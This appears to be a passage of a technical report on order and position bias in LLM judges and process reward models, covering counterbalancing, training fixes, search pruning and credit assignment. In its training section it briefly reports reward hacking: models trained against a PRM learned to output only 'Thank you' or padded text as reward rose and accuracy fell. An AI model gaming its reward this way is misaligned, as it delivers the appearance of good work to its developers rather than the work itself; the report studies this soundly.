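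Perfect balance may not be worth much effort when the aim is only to get better scores. In the experiments on score options, ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten did, and five achieved 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times achieved only 8%, so most of the benefit came from varying the order rather than asking more often. The improvement was mainly in judges with a strong bias. However, a very small set of random orders can be poorly balanced. With three random orders of four candidates, any given candidate has a 42% chance of never coming first.

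A model may also be biased toward an option's label, such as A, B, C or D, rather than its position. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D, the last option, on 22 of 50 questions. Its developers then ran each question three times with the option texts under different letters and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of only two answers. D was always the last letter, so the vote counteracts both biases without showing which one the system had. Telling them apart would also require changing the order of the letters.

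### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The Latin square works in the example above because the effect of each place is the same for every candidate. In general terms, the score of item i in place j is

Yᵢⱼ = μ + qᵢ + pⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, qᵢ is the item's quality, pⱼ is the effect of the place and eᵢⱼ is random noise. If every item appears equally often in every place, the average for item i is

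Ȳᵢ = μ + qᵢ + p̄ + ēᵢ

The average place effect p̄ is the same for all items, so it cancels out when we compare them. The remaining noise ēᵢ shrinks as the number of orders grows.

For a pair of candidates, the same data can also measure the size of the bias. Let Y be the share of verdicts for whichever candidate comes first, d the advantage A has on merit, and p the advantage of coming first. Then

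Y(A first) = ½ + d + p

Y(B first) = ½ − d + p

Half the difference between the two lines is d, and their sum minus 1 is 2p. *OSCAR* (2026) measures position bias with this sum, using 7,114 groups of judgments in which the same judge saw the same two responses in both orders. Counting how often a judge picks the first response is less reliable, because the better response may come first more often.

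A share can't exceed 100%, so an effect of constant size makes more sense on the log-odds (logit) scale. Applied to the accuracies from *FormalRewardBench*, half the sum of the two log-odds gives a rough measure of ability and half the difference gives the position effect:

| Judge | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Ability | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 1.28 | 0.45 |
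| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 0.35 | 2.57 |

For Opus, the difference between the proofs matters almost three times as much as their order. For the DeepSeek model, order matters about seven times as much as correctness. These figures pool easy and hard pairs, so they are approximate.

A position effect that is constant in log-odds also helps explain why Shi and colleagues found that bias depends on the quality gap between candidates. Like the influence of an earlier verdict, the same shift can decide a close pair but rarely changes the result of an easy one.

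Averaging fails when the benefit of a place depends on what is in it, which statisticians call an interaction. The formula then has an extra term:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + qᵢ + pⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The average for item i now includes the average of gᵢⱼ over all places, and that second average can differ between items. Suppose a plain, correct step scores 7 in either place, while a wrong but persuasive step scores 6 when it comes second and 9 when it comes first, because the judge then reads the correct step as a departure from the wrong one.

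| Step | Shown first | Shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Wrong, persuasive | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

The wrong step gets the higher average score, even though the judge ranks the two steps correctly when the correct one comes first. Using every possible order wouldn't help, because swapping two steps already covers both orders. To find out whether a grader has this problem, researchers could plant errors in some candidates and compare how much position changes the scores of correct and faulty ones. If position affects both about equally, averaging is fairly safe.

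The same limit applies to corrections made after the fact. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluated AI responses to job tasks, showed the responses in a fixed order in one wave and a random order in another. It then estimated the effect of each place and adjusted the ratings from the fixed-order wave. This is useful when repeating the evaluation would cost too much, but it gives every response in a given place the same correction, however good the response is. (As printed, the formula also adds the estimated place effect to the rating. If the effect is to disappear, it should be subtracted.)

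### The cost of treating inconsistent verdicts as ties

A common alternative to averaging is to accept a verdict only if the judge picks the same candidate in both orders, and to call every other pair a tie. With Claude Opus 4.6 on *Tampered ML*, this rule would leave 47% of pairs without a winner. The model was right in both orders on about 43% of pairs and wrong in both on about 10%, so its accuracy on the pairs with a winner would be about 81%, compared with 66% on single verdicts. Deciding the ties by coin toss would bring overall accuracy back to 66%, so the rule identifies the more trustworthy verdicts but doesn't make the judge any better on the rest.

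The discarded pairs tend to be close ones, where a small preference for one position is enough to change the verdict, and these may be the comparisons for which people most need a grader. Some ties also come from random variation, since a judge that samples its answers can contradict itself even when it sees the same order twice. Repeating each order a few times would separate this noise from position bias.

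Calling a tie when the two orders give different verdicts also discards information about how sure the judge was. Suppose a judge prefers step A with 95% probability when A comes first, and prefers B with 60% probability after the swap. The rule gives a tie, but the average log-odds for A are (2.94 − 0.41) / 2 = 1.27, or a 78% preference for A. Averaging keeps this information when a model gives usable probabilities or detailed scores. However, it assumes that the position effect is equally large in both orders.

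### Training graders to ignore order

Developers can also try to remove the bias during training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a list of criteria and another uses it to compare two responses. They shuffled the order of the responses while training the judge, then tested it and four other judges with the responses in one order, in the reverse order and in a random mix. The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the average gap between the best and worst arrangements over six test sets:

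| Judge | One order | Reverse order | Random mix | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.27 |

Testing RRM-7B in only one order could have made it look either competent or much worse than chance. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 52.7%, so on this test it had almost no ability to tell which response was better.

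Xu, Liu and colleagues credit the shuffling for Rubric-ARM's stability, but they didn't compare it with a version trained without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier model that learned to judge from examples instead of through reinforcement learning, was already fairly stable, so explicit criteria may explain part of Rubric-ARM's stability. A small gap in overall accuracy also doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

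Shuffling has a weakness on pairs that the judge can't decide. Always picking the first response is then right half the time, just like guessing, so training has no reason to discourage it. A reward for being right in both orders does discourage it:

| What the judge does when it can't tell | Right in one random order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% |
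| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 50% |

(The last row assumes that length is unrelated to quality.) The stricter reward makes it useless to prefer whichever response comes first, but it favours any other consistent habit, such as preferring longer responses. Developers who use it would need to check that they haven't replaced one bias with another.

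In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several of these methods to train a judge of creative writing. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs of responses with known preferences, each in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs where Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders. The discarded pairs probably included many of those closest in quality.

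During reinforcement learning, they also adjusted how much the judge learned from each correct verdict. If 60 verdicts in a batch of 100 favour the first response, a correct verdict for the first response counts 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for the second counts 1.2 times. This pushes the judge back towards an even split. But a judge can split its verdicts evenly over a whole batch and still have opposite biases on different questions, as the results for GPT-4.1-mini suggest.

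Developers have to decide what reward a writing model should get when the judge's verdicts disagree. Rubric-ARM compares each new response with a reference response in both orders and gives half a point for each win, so a split verdict earns a neutral 0.5. *Writing-Zero* gives +1 only if the new response wins every vote and −1 otherwise, so a split verdict counts as a loss. If the votes include both orders, two equally good responses with a 40% chance of a split verdict would each win 30% of the time and earn an average of −0.4. *Writing-Zero* describes its rewards as averaging zero, but that holds only if the votes always agree.

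In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that give each response a single score. They moved the correct answer among the options of multiple-choice questions and found position bias in all five models, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. A reward model that scores one response at a time can therefore still be biased by the order of items within the text it reads.

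To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to position. They average the states for two contrasting sets of examples, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. If h is the model's state for a new response and p is this direction, they replace h with

h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes everything in the state that lies along p. If the scoring layer multiplies the state by weights w, the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p). The edit therefore has no effect if the scoring layer ignores that direction, and it also removes any information about quality that happens to lie along it.

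The edit significantly reduced position bias in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues consider this no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on that benchmark. Developers could try the same edit on a discriminative PRM, which has a similar scoring layer. They would first need examples that differ only in position, because a direction found by comparing early steps with late ones would also capture differences in content and difficulty.

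## How position errors spread into selection, search and training

Grading errors that depend on a step's position can cause harm wherever a step grader is used. When a grader chooses between finished traces, these errors can rank a flawed trace above a sound one. During search, they can cause a correct solution to be discarded before the model finishes writing it. In training, they can change which mistakes a model learns to avoid. Experiments have linked poor step scores to failures in all three settings, but they rarely isolate the effect of position, so much of the argument that position errors cause harm relies on arithmetic.

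### Choosing between finished traces

Suppose two five-step traces contain the same flaw, at step 1 in trace A and at step 5 in trace B. The grader gives the early flaw 0.6, the late flaw 0.3 and every other step 0.9. A third trace, C, is sound, but its third step is unusual and the grader gives it only 0.5. The four common aggregation rules produce these trace scores:

| Rule | A: flaw at step 1 | B: flaw at step 5 | C: no flaw |
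|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Last | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A beats B under all four rules, although the two are equally flawed. Choosing A over B does no harm by itself, because both are wrong, but A also beats C, the sound trace, under three of the rules and ties with it under the last-step rule. C beats B under all four. Best-of-N selection would therefore reject the flaw when it comes late and often select it when it comes early.

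Trace length changes the size of the advantage only under the mean. With 30 steps instead of five, A's lead over B under the mean shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, while the product still gives A twice B's score. But the mean also dilutes the flaw itself, so it isn't a good remedy. The example assumes that each score rates one step. If a PRM rates all the steps so far and detects the early flaw, A's later scores should also be lower.

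In practice, the choice between the four rules may matter little. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose the best of eight solutions on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Average accuracy was 72.7% with the last score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the mean and 72.0% with the product, and the differences were not significant. Summing the scores (67.6%) or taking the highest one (68.8%) was clearly worse. A sum favours longer traces, and the highest score ignores every flaw. The similar results for the four common rules don't rule out position errors in the PRM, because all four can pass on the same error in the same direction, as they do for A and B.

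### Accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones

In the example, the grader is too lenient with A's flaw and too harsh on C's unusual step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses "false positive" for a wrong step that the PRM accepts and "false negative" for a correct step that it rejects. The paper argues that leniency does more damage, and proposes a training method, PRISM, to reduce it.

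The paper partly attributes the PRMs' leniency to PRM800K's skew toward correct step labels. In that dataset, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole traces are, because a single mistake makes a trace wrong even if many of its steps are correct. The analysis doesn't break the skew down by step position, so it doesn't show whether PRMs are more lenient early or late in a trace.

The argument about damage starts from a grader that simply accepts or rejects whole traces. Let p be the share of traces that are right, α the share of wrong traces that the grader accepts, and β the share of right traces that it rejects. With enough samples, the chance that best-of-N selects a right trace approaches

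p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

If half the traces are right and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong ones but rejects none of the right ones, accuracy can't rise above 83%, however many traces the model writes. If the grader instead rejects 20% of the right traces and accepts no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100% as the model writes more traces, because the extra traces make up for the rejected ones.

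When the grader makes no false positives, false negatives only slow things down. When it makes both mistakes 20% of the time, false negatives also lower the ceiling, from 83% to 80%, because fewer of the accepted traces are right.

Position determines which errors the grader misses. Suppose early and late flaws are equally common among the wrong traces, and the grader accepts 36% of traces with an early flaw and 4% of those with a late one. The average is still 20% and the ceiling is still 83%, but 90% of the wrong traces it selects will have an early flaw.

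PRISM trains a PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same earlier steps. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ and r₋ are the two scores and σ is the function that turns a difference in log-odds into a probability. Both candidates stand in the same place, so adding a fixed amount to every score at that place leaves the loss unchanged. This form of training therefore gives a PRM no reason to score late steps lower just because "wrong" labels are more common there.

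PRISM's way of getting more pairs could also make order effects worse. It takes a later step from the same trace and treats it as a wrong next step, on the grounds that it comes too early. This expands about 26,000 pairs to roughly 220,000. The label is fair if the later step needs a result that the trace hasn't reached. But in the trace a = 6, b = 4, a + b = 10, this method would label b = 4 as a wrong first step, although b doesn't depend on a. A PRM trained on many such pairs might learn to penalise valid reorderings.

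On the benchmark from Song and colleagues, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training on a similarly enlarged dataset with the usual loss, which grades one step at a time, reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%. If PRISM's error rates applied to whole traces and half of the traces were right, the best-of-N ceiling would rise from 58% to 65%, so the trade would be worthwhile. The trade is less attractive for locating errors, because the F1 score on *ProcessBench* after the final training stage was slightly higher on one of the four problem sets and lower on the other three.

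### Pruning during search

In guided search, a grader scores traces while a model is still writing them. In the simplest version, step-level beam search, the model proposes several continuations at each step, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps only the best few. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that a false negative can permanently remove a promising branch, while a false positive can waste much of the search budget on a bad one.

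A correct path survives only if the search keeps it at every step. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct step with probability eₜ at step t, and these mistakes are independent, then

P(path survives) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, a correct ten-step path has a 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 60%, of having every step accepted. At a rate of 1% the chance is about 90%, and at 10% it is about 35%.

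Position matters when a grader wrongly rejects a step that several correct solutions share. Suppose four correct solutions have the same first step and separate only at step 9. A 5% rejection rate at the first step gives a 5% chance of losing all four. With the same rate at step 9, the search loses all four only if the grader makes four separate mistakes, which happens about 6 times in a million. A search can still recover from an early rejection if the model has proposed another good first step. For a single path, position hardly matters. A 10% rejection rate on five steps and zero on the rest leaves a 59% chance of survival, whether those five steps come first or last.

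A wrongly accepted step does a different kind of harm. If the search keeps four partial traces and one contains a fatal mistake, a quarter of the next round's computation goes to extending that trace, and this may continue to the end if its later steps look sound. The flawed trace may also displace a correct one. When a search keeps only one trace, overrating a wrong step can make it discard the right one. The asymmetry in best-of-N therefore doesn't carry over directly to a narrow search.

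Many position errors have no effect on beam search. All the candidates at step 3 have three steps, so if the PRM scores the third step 0.2 too low in every candidate, their ranking stays the same. The error matters if the search rejects everything below a fixed cut-off, or if it compares partial traces of different lengths.

Cinquin and colleagues tested comparisons within the same depth and across depths. A greedy search that chose among continuations at the same depth and kept one path reached 71.6% accuracy. Greedy best-first search, which always continues the highest-scoring partial trace at any depth, reached 46.0%. A PRM whose scores mean different things at different depths would cause such a gap, but the results don't rule out other causes, such as searches that never reach an answer.

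Random error is harder to escape, because a search picks the highest of many scores and so favours candidates that the PRM overrates. Joo and Klabjan show that this risk grows with the number of bad candidates. Suppose one viable candidate competes with several doomed ones whose true scores are all lower by the same gap, and every score has independent, normally distributed noise. The table gives the chance that a doomed candidate comes out on top:

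| Doomed candidates | Noise is half the gap | Noise equals the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | 18% | 45% |
| 15 | 41% | 74% |

If scores are noisier at early steps, the early choices fall in the right-hand column. Joo and Klabjan assume, citing earlier work, that errors are at least as large at early steps as at late ones, but they don't measure this. Cinquin and colleagues provide some support, finding that the correlation between a PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a trace and 0.37 ten steps before the end. Even an ideal forecaster would show part of this drop, so it isn't evidence of an order effect. But it does mean that scores are least informative at the early steps, where search makes its most far-reaching choices.

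A grader can also judge a step correctly but too late to guide the choice of that step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which a model makes a series of yes-or-no choices and each "yes" adds to the reward. With correct scores, the target method would choose "yes" 73% of the time. If each score arrives one step late, it carries no information about the current choice, and the rate falls to 50%, the same as with no guidance. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tends to report errors late, so it may have a milder form of this problem. The paper proposes a search that can erase recent steps, because a late score still shows that the previous choice was bad.

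### Evidence from guided search

Searches often discard correct paths. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) took problems that a search had failed to solve and used Monte Carlo completions to check which partial traces could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, such a trace was available at some stage but the search kept none. These figures come from searches guided by value models, but Yu, Li and Wang expect a similar pattern with PRMs.

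Cinquin and colleagues also compared PRM-guided search with writing many independent solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was right. On grade-school problems, search solved over 20 percentage points more when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points fewer when each produced 32. On competition problems, search was nearly 30 points behind with 32 solutions. This measure favours independent solutions because they are more varied, and it leaves out the difficulty of choosing one. When they required a single final answer, the best beam search reached 71.9%, which was not significantly different from best-of-8, but beam search generated considerably more text.

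The problem can appear at the first selection. When Yu, Li and Wang increased the number of candidate opening steps to as many as 256, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the graders kept a viable one only slightly more often, or even less often.

Delaying the choice of which partial solutions to keep can help. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored partial solutions higher than their chance of success justified. They used particle filtering, which keeps a set of partial solutions and repeatedly redraws it, with higher-scoring ones more likely to stay. Their version made the odds of staying more even whenever a few solutions began to dominate during the first half of the steps. The number of competition problems solved rose from 77 to 85 out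 of 128 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 90 to 91 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Overconfidence that raises every score by the same amount can't explain the gain, because it doesn't change the odds of being redrawn. The damage must come from unjustified differences between early scores. Making the odds more even would help whether those differences were systematic or random, so the experiment supports caution at early steps but doesn't show an order effect.

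### Credit for steps in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat steps that earned more credit than average. The usual method gives each step credit for its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a method named PURE, which uses the lowest reward instead. Without any discount for distant rewards, the credit for step t is:

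- summed: Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ
- minimum-based: Gₜ = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where w is the position of the lowest reward. The table applies both methods to traces A and B, with scores rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8, 0.6 becomes 0.2 and 0.3 becomes −0.4.

| Step | A, summed | B, summed | A, minimum | B, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
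| 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Under summed credit, later scores affect more steps. The score of step 5 enters the credit of all five steps, while the score of step 1 affects only step 1. Under minimum-based credit, the step that the grader scores most harshly determines the credit. In B that is the last step, so every step shares the blame, while in A it is the first, so no later step counts.

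Both methods treat A better than B at every step, so training would discourage the flaw less at the start than at the end. After enough training, the model's remaining mistakes should be concentrated in early steps. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an observed result. To test it, an experimenter could use problems where a program can check every step, train one model with a grader that misses early errors and another with a grader that misses late ones, and compare where the two models make mistakes.

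Cheng and colleagues provide related evidence that a grader that scores certain steps higher can change what a model writes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM as the only source of reward. One example solution opens with three steps of general thinking, which score well, followed by six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. Summed credit made the thinking more likely and the wrong steps less likely, and the model learned to think without solving the problem. Pan and colleagues describe the general weakness as letting a few high-reward steps make up for incorrect ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute their result to the type of step, although the thinking also came first in this example.

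Training with summed credit collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With minimum-based credit, training stayed stable for over 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. But at update 270, the PRM's reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems reduced this exploitation of the PRM and raised the average to 53.3%.

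Minimum-based credit depends heavily on the PRM giving its lowest score to the right step. If the PRM wrongly gives that score to a correct step 2, a real error at step 8 gets a credit of zero and is not directly penalized. When the lowest score falls on the final step, as it often does with some PRMs, every step receives that score, and the method works much like rewarding only the outcome.

In one failure that Cheng and colleagues report, some models learned to answer with only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". This failure comes from the order in which a PRM processes text. A causal PRM scores each step without the later ones, so it can't penalise the model for writing nothing else. This isn't strictly an order effect, because no one rearranged the steps, but it shows a model learning to exploit a limit on the grader's input.

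In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) still add up the step rewards but define them differently. Their model estimates h(t), the chance that step t goes wrong if every earlier step was right, and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The reward for a sound step is at most zero, so extra good steps can't make up for a bad one. The sum of the rewards is the logarithm of the product of the step scores, 1 − h(t).

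Without using known answers, this method reached 77.8% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76.0% for PURE and 71.6% for an ordinary PRM. During training with the ordinary PRM, rewards rose while accuracy fell and the text became repetitive. The new reward protects against padding, but not against position errors. If the model gave the flaws in A and B success chances of 0.6 and 0.3, the penalties would be −0.51 and −1.20, so the early flaw would still receive less than half the penalty of the other.

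PRISM's training results are mixed. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* compared training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PRISM and with the original Qwen PRM. Accuracy was higher with PRISM on grade-school problems (42.5% against 31.2%) and on two sets of competition problems (9.6% against 3.6%, and 15.8% against 14.2%). It was slightly lower on two other sets, and both models scored zero on the hardest one. Accepting fewer wrong steps may explain the gains, but PRISM also rejects more correct steps and was trained on different examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

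## Correcting for order when steps cannot be shuffled freely

Survey researchers can usually rotate their questions, and a developer comparing two candidates can swap them, but most steps in a reasoning trace must stay in place because they use the results of earlier steps. The remaining options are to average over the few orders that are still valid, change the grader's input, or correct the scores afterwards. Some of these methods make critics better at finding errors, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of them makes step scores depend less on order.

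### How many valid orders a trace has

The dependency graph determines the number of valid orders. A strict chain, in which every step uses the one before it, has exactly one, so counterbalancing is impossible. Now suppose a trace has a chain of three steps (A1, A2, A3), an independent chain of two (B1, B2) and a final step C that combines their results. C has to come last. The other five steps can interleave in any way that keeps each chain in order, so the only choice is which two of the first five places go to the B steps:

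5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

If every step except the last feeds exactly one later step, there is a general formula for n steps:

number of valid orders = n! / (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the number of steps that step i depends on, directly or indirectly, plus one for step i itself. For this trace, the formula gives 720 / (1 × 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 6) = 10.

The formula fails when a step feeds several later ones, and counting by hand is error-prone. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 valid orders for a school problem about a milk refund, but the dependencies it gives allow 24. Its counts also include facts copied from the question. In a problem about snowshoes for sled dogs, six statements have ten valid orders, but three of them are facts given in the question, such as the price of a pair. The other three are calculations that form a chain, so they have only one valid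 order.

Real traces are often close to strict chains. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) mapped the premises of each step in solutions to school and competition problems. The average trace had 7.3 steps and a longest dependency chain of length 6.0. A seven-step trace whose longest chain has six steps can be validly ordered in two to seven ways, depending on how the seventh step connects to the others.

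Even ten valid orders don't balance places the way a Latin square does. The table shows how often each step of the example stands in each place:

| Step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
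| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

### Averaging over valid orders

To average over orders, a developer builds the dependency graph, draws several valid orders, has the PRM score each one, and averages each step's scores. Shuffling three As and two Bs, then filling in each chain's steps in order, makes every valid order equally likely. Choosing at random among the steps whose premises are already in place does not, because it starts with A1 half the time, while six of the ten valid orders start with A1.

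Suppose a PRM lowers a step's score by 0.02 for each position later in the trace. If the original order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, C, then B1 loses 0.06 more than A1. Averaging over all ten valid orders, which keep the A steps and the B steps in sequence and C last, reduces that gap to 0.01. The gap between A1 and C only falls from 0.10 to 0.09. Averaging makes comparisons between parallel branches fairer, but it does little for steps at opposite ends of a chain.

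Ten orders also cost about ten times as much computation as one, apart from any savings on shared openings. Mistakes in the graph add another problem. Annotators judged about one in nine reordered traces in *EST-PRM* invalid. At that rate, ten independent draws would include at least one invalid order 70% of the time. (Mistakes probably cluster in certain traces, so the real figure may be lower.)

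Another risk is that an unnatural order lowers scores by itself. Even if Math-Shepherd's whole loss of correlation in *EST-PRM* came from random noise that was independent between orders, averaging four reorderings would restore the correlation only to about 0.32, and averaging ten to about 0.35. Both are below the 0.38 of the original order, so the developer would have done better to keep that order. Averaging can beat the original order only if that order has a distortion of its own that the other orders cancel.

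Asking a language model to repair the connecting words after each move might help, but the repair could change the content. Developers could more safely use reordering to flag steps whose scores vary widely between valid orders. A person could then check those steps, so the developers wouldn't need to trust the average scores.

### Checking each step in a separate call

Checking each step in a new call keeps a critic's earlier verdicts out of its input, and can also keep out later steps and the final answer.

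The cleanest test of checking steps separately is an experiment by Fang and colleagues. They generated number triangles, in which each row adds neighbouring pairs from the row above until a single number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the triangles, they changed one digit in one result and calculated the later rows from the altered number. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the whole calculation in one pass, its F1 score on eight-number triangles was 49.5. When it checked each addition in its own call, the score was 98.1. On triangles with two starting numbers, which require only one addition, it scored 99.6 with the first method and 98.7 with the second.

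Each of those calls contained only one equation. The input is the same whether the equation comes first or last, so its position can't affect the verdict. This also means the critic can't detect a number copied wrongly from the row above, but that didn't matter here because the planted errors were all in the sums.

Ordinary solutions need more context. On *ProcessBench*, the critic received the question, all the earlier paragraphs and the current one, and it stopped at the first paragraph it rejected. The table compares this with a one-pass check on the benchmark's 1,000 competition problems:

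| Critic | Sound solutions accepted, one pass → separate calls | First errors found, one pass → separate calls | F1, one pass → separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% → 80.7% | 23.7% → 41.7% | 34.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.6% → 89.1% | 33.3% → 61.4% | 49.4 → 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.9% → 90.3% | 45.3% → 64.4% | 60.7 → 75.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.1% → 79.3% | 38.4% → 65.1% | 54.4 → 71.5 |
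| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.8% → 79.3% | 55.2% → 67.0% | 63.9 → 72.6 |

All five critics found more errors with separate calls than in one pass. In the snowshoe problem, for instance, the solution assumes that a pair of snowshoes covers one leg. The one-pass check accepted this, but the separate call on that paragraph rejected it because a pair covers two legs.

Three of the critics also rejected sound solutions more often, and Llama did so much more often. Each call adds another chance of a false alarm, so the problem grows with the length of the trace.

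It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from order, because separate calls also give the critic far more room to reason. On the school problems in *ProcessBench*, they produced five times as much output text as one pass and cost 3.6 times as much. On the triangles, they cost 9.5 times as much. Fang and colleagues compared the separate calls with a single one-pass check, but a fairer baseline would be several one-pass checks with the same total budget.

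Their prompt also presents the earlier paragraphs under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps", so the critic still learns that each one was accepted. A neutral heading would avoid this. The earlier steps keep their original order, so a critic could still rely too heavily on the nearest text or on the opening.

### Showing a step only with its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues go further and also remove most of the earlier steps. Their method, premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC), first has a language model identify the current step's premises, which are the earlier steps it uses directly. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and their premises, and marks any sound step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error".

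In the short trace from the start of this report, the grader would judge a + b = 10 with a = 6 and b = 4 in its input. If the developer always lists premises in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, swapping the first two steps leaves that input unchanged. The verdict on the step then cannot depend on their order, provided the model finds the same premises either way.

When a step correctly uses a wrong result, PARC's label records both the valid reasoning and the inherited mistake.

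To test it, Mukherjee and colleagues used 607 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written, some with errors that GPT-4o had added. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The table shows accuracy on steps from competition problems, and the share of true premises that each model found:

| Model | All earlier steps | Premises the model found | Reference premises | True premises found |
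|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 54.9% | 56.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.3% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.0% | 69.5% | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 89.8% |

The obvious weakness is that the model can miss a premise. If it misses b = 4, the grader has to judge a + b = 10 with b undefined and may reject a sound step. The traces contained about 11 premise links each, so a model that finds 90% of the links would find all of them in only 31% of traces, if its misses were independent. Including an unnecessary premise does less harm, because it only restores some of the context that the method tries to remove.

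Yet missed premises explain little of the pattern in the table. Qwen2.5 7B found the fewest premises and still gained almost 10 points, while Llama 3.1 8B found many more and lost 5. Giving Llama the reference premises hardly helped. Its main problem seems to be that it rejects correct steps when they appear without their usual context. Its accuracy on sound solutions fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 98.6% to 91.8%.

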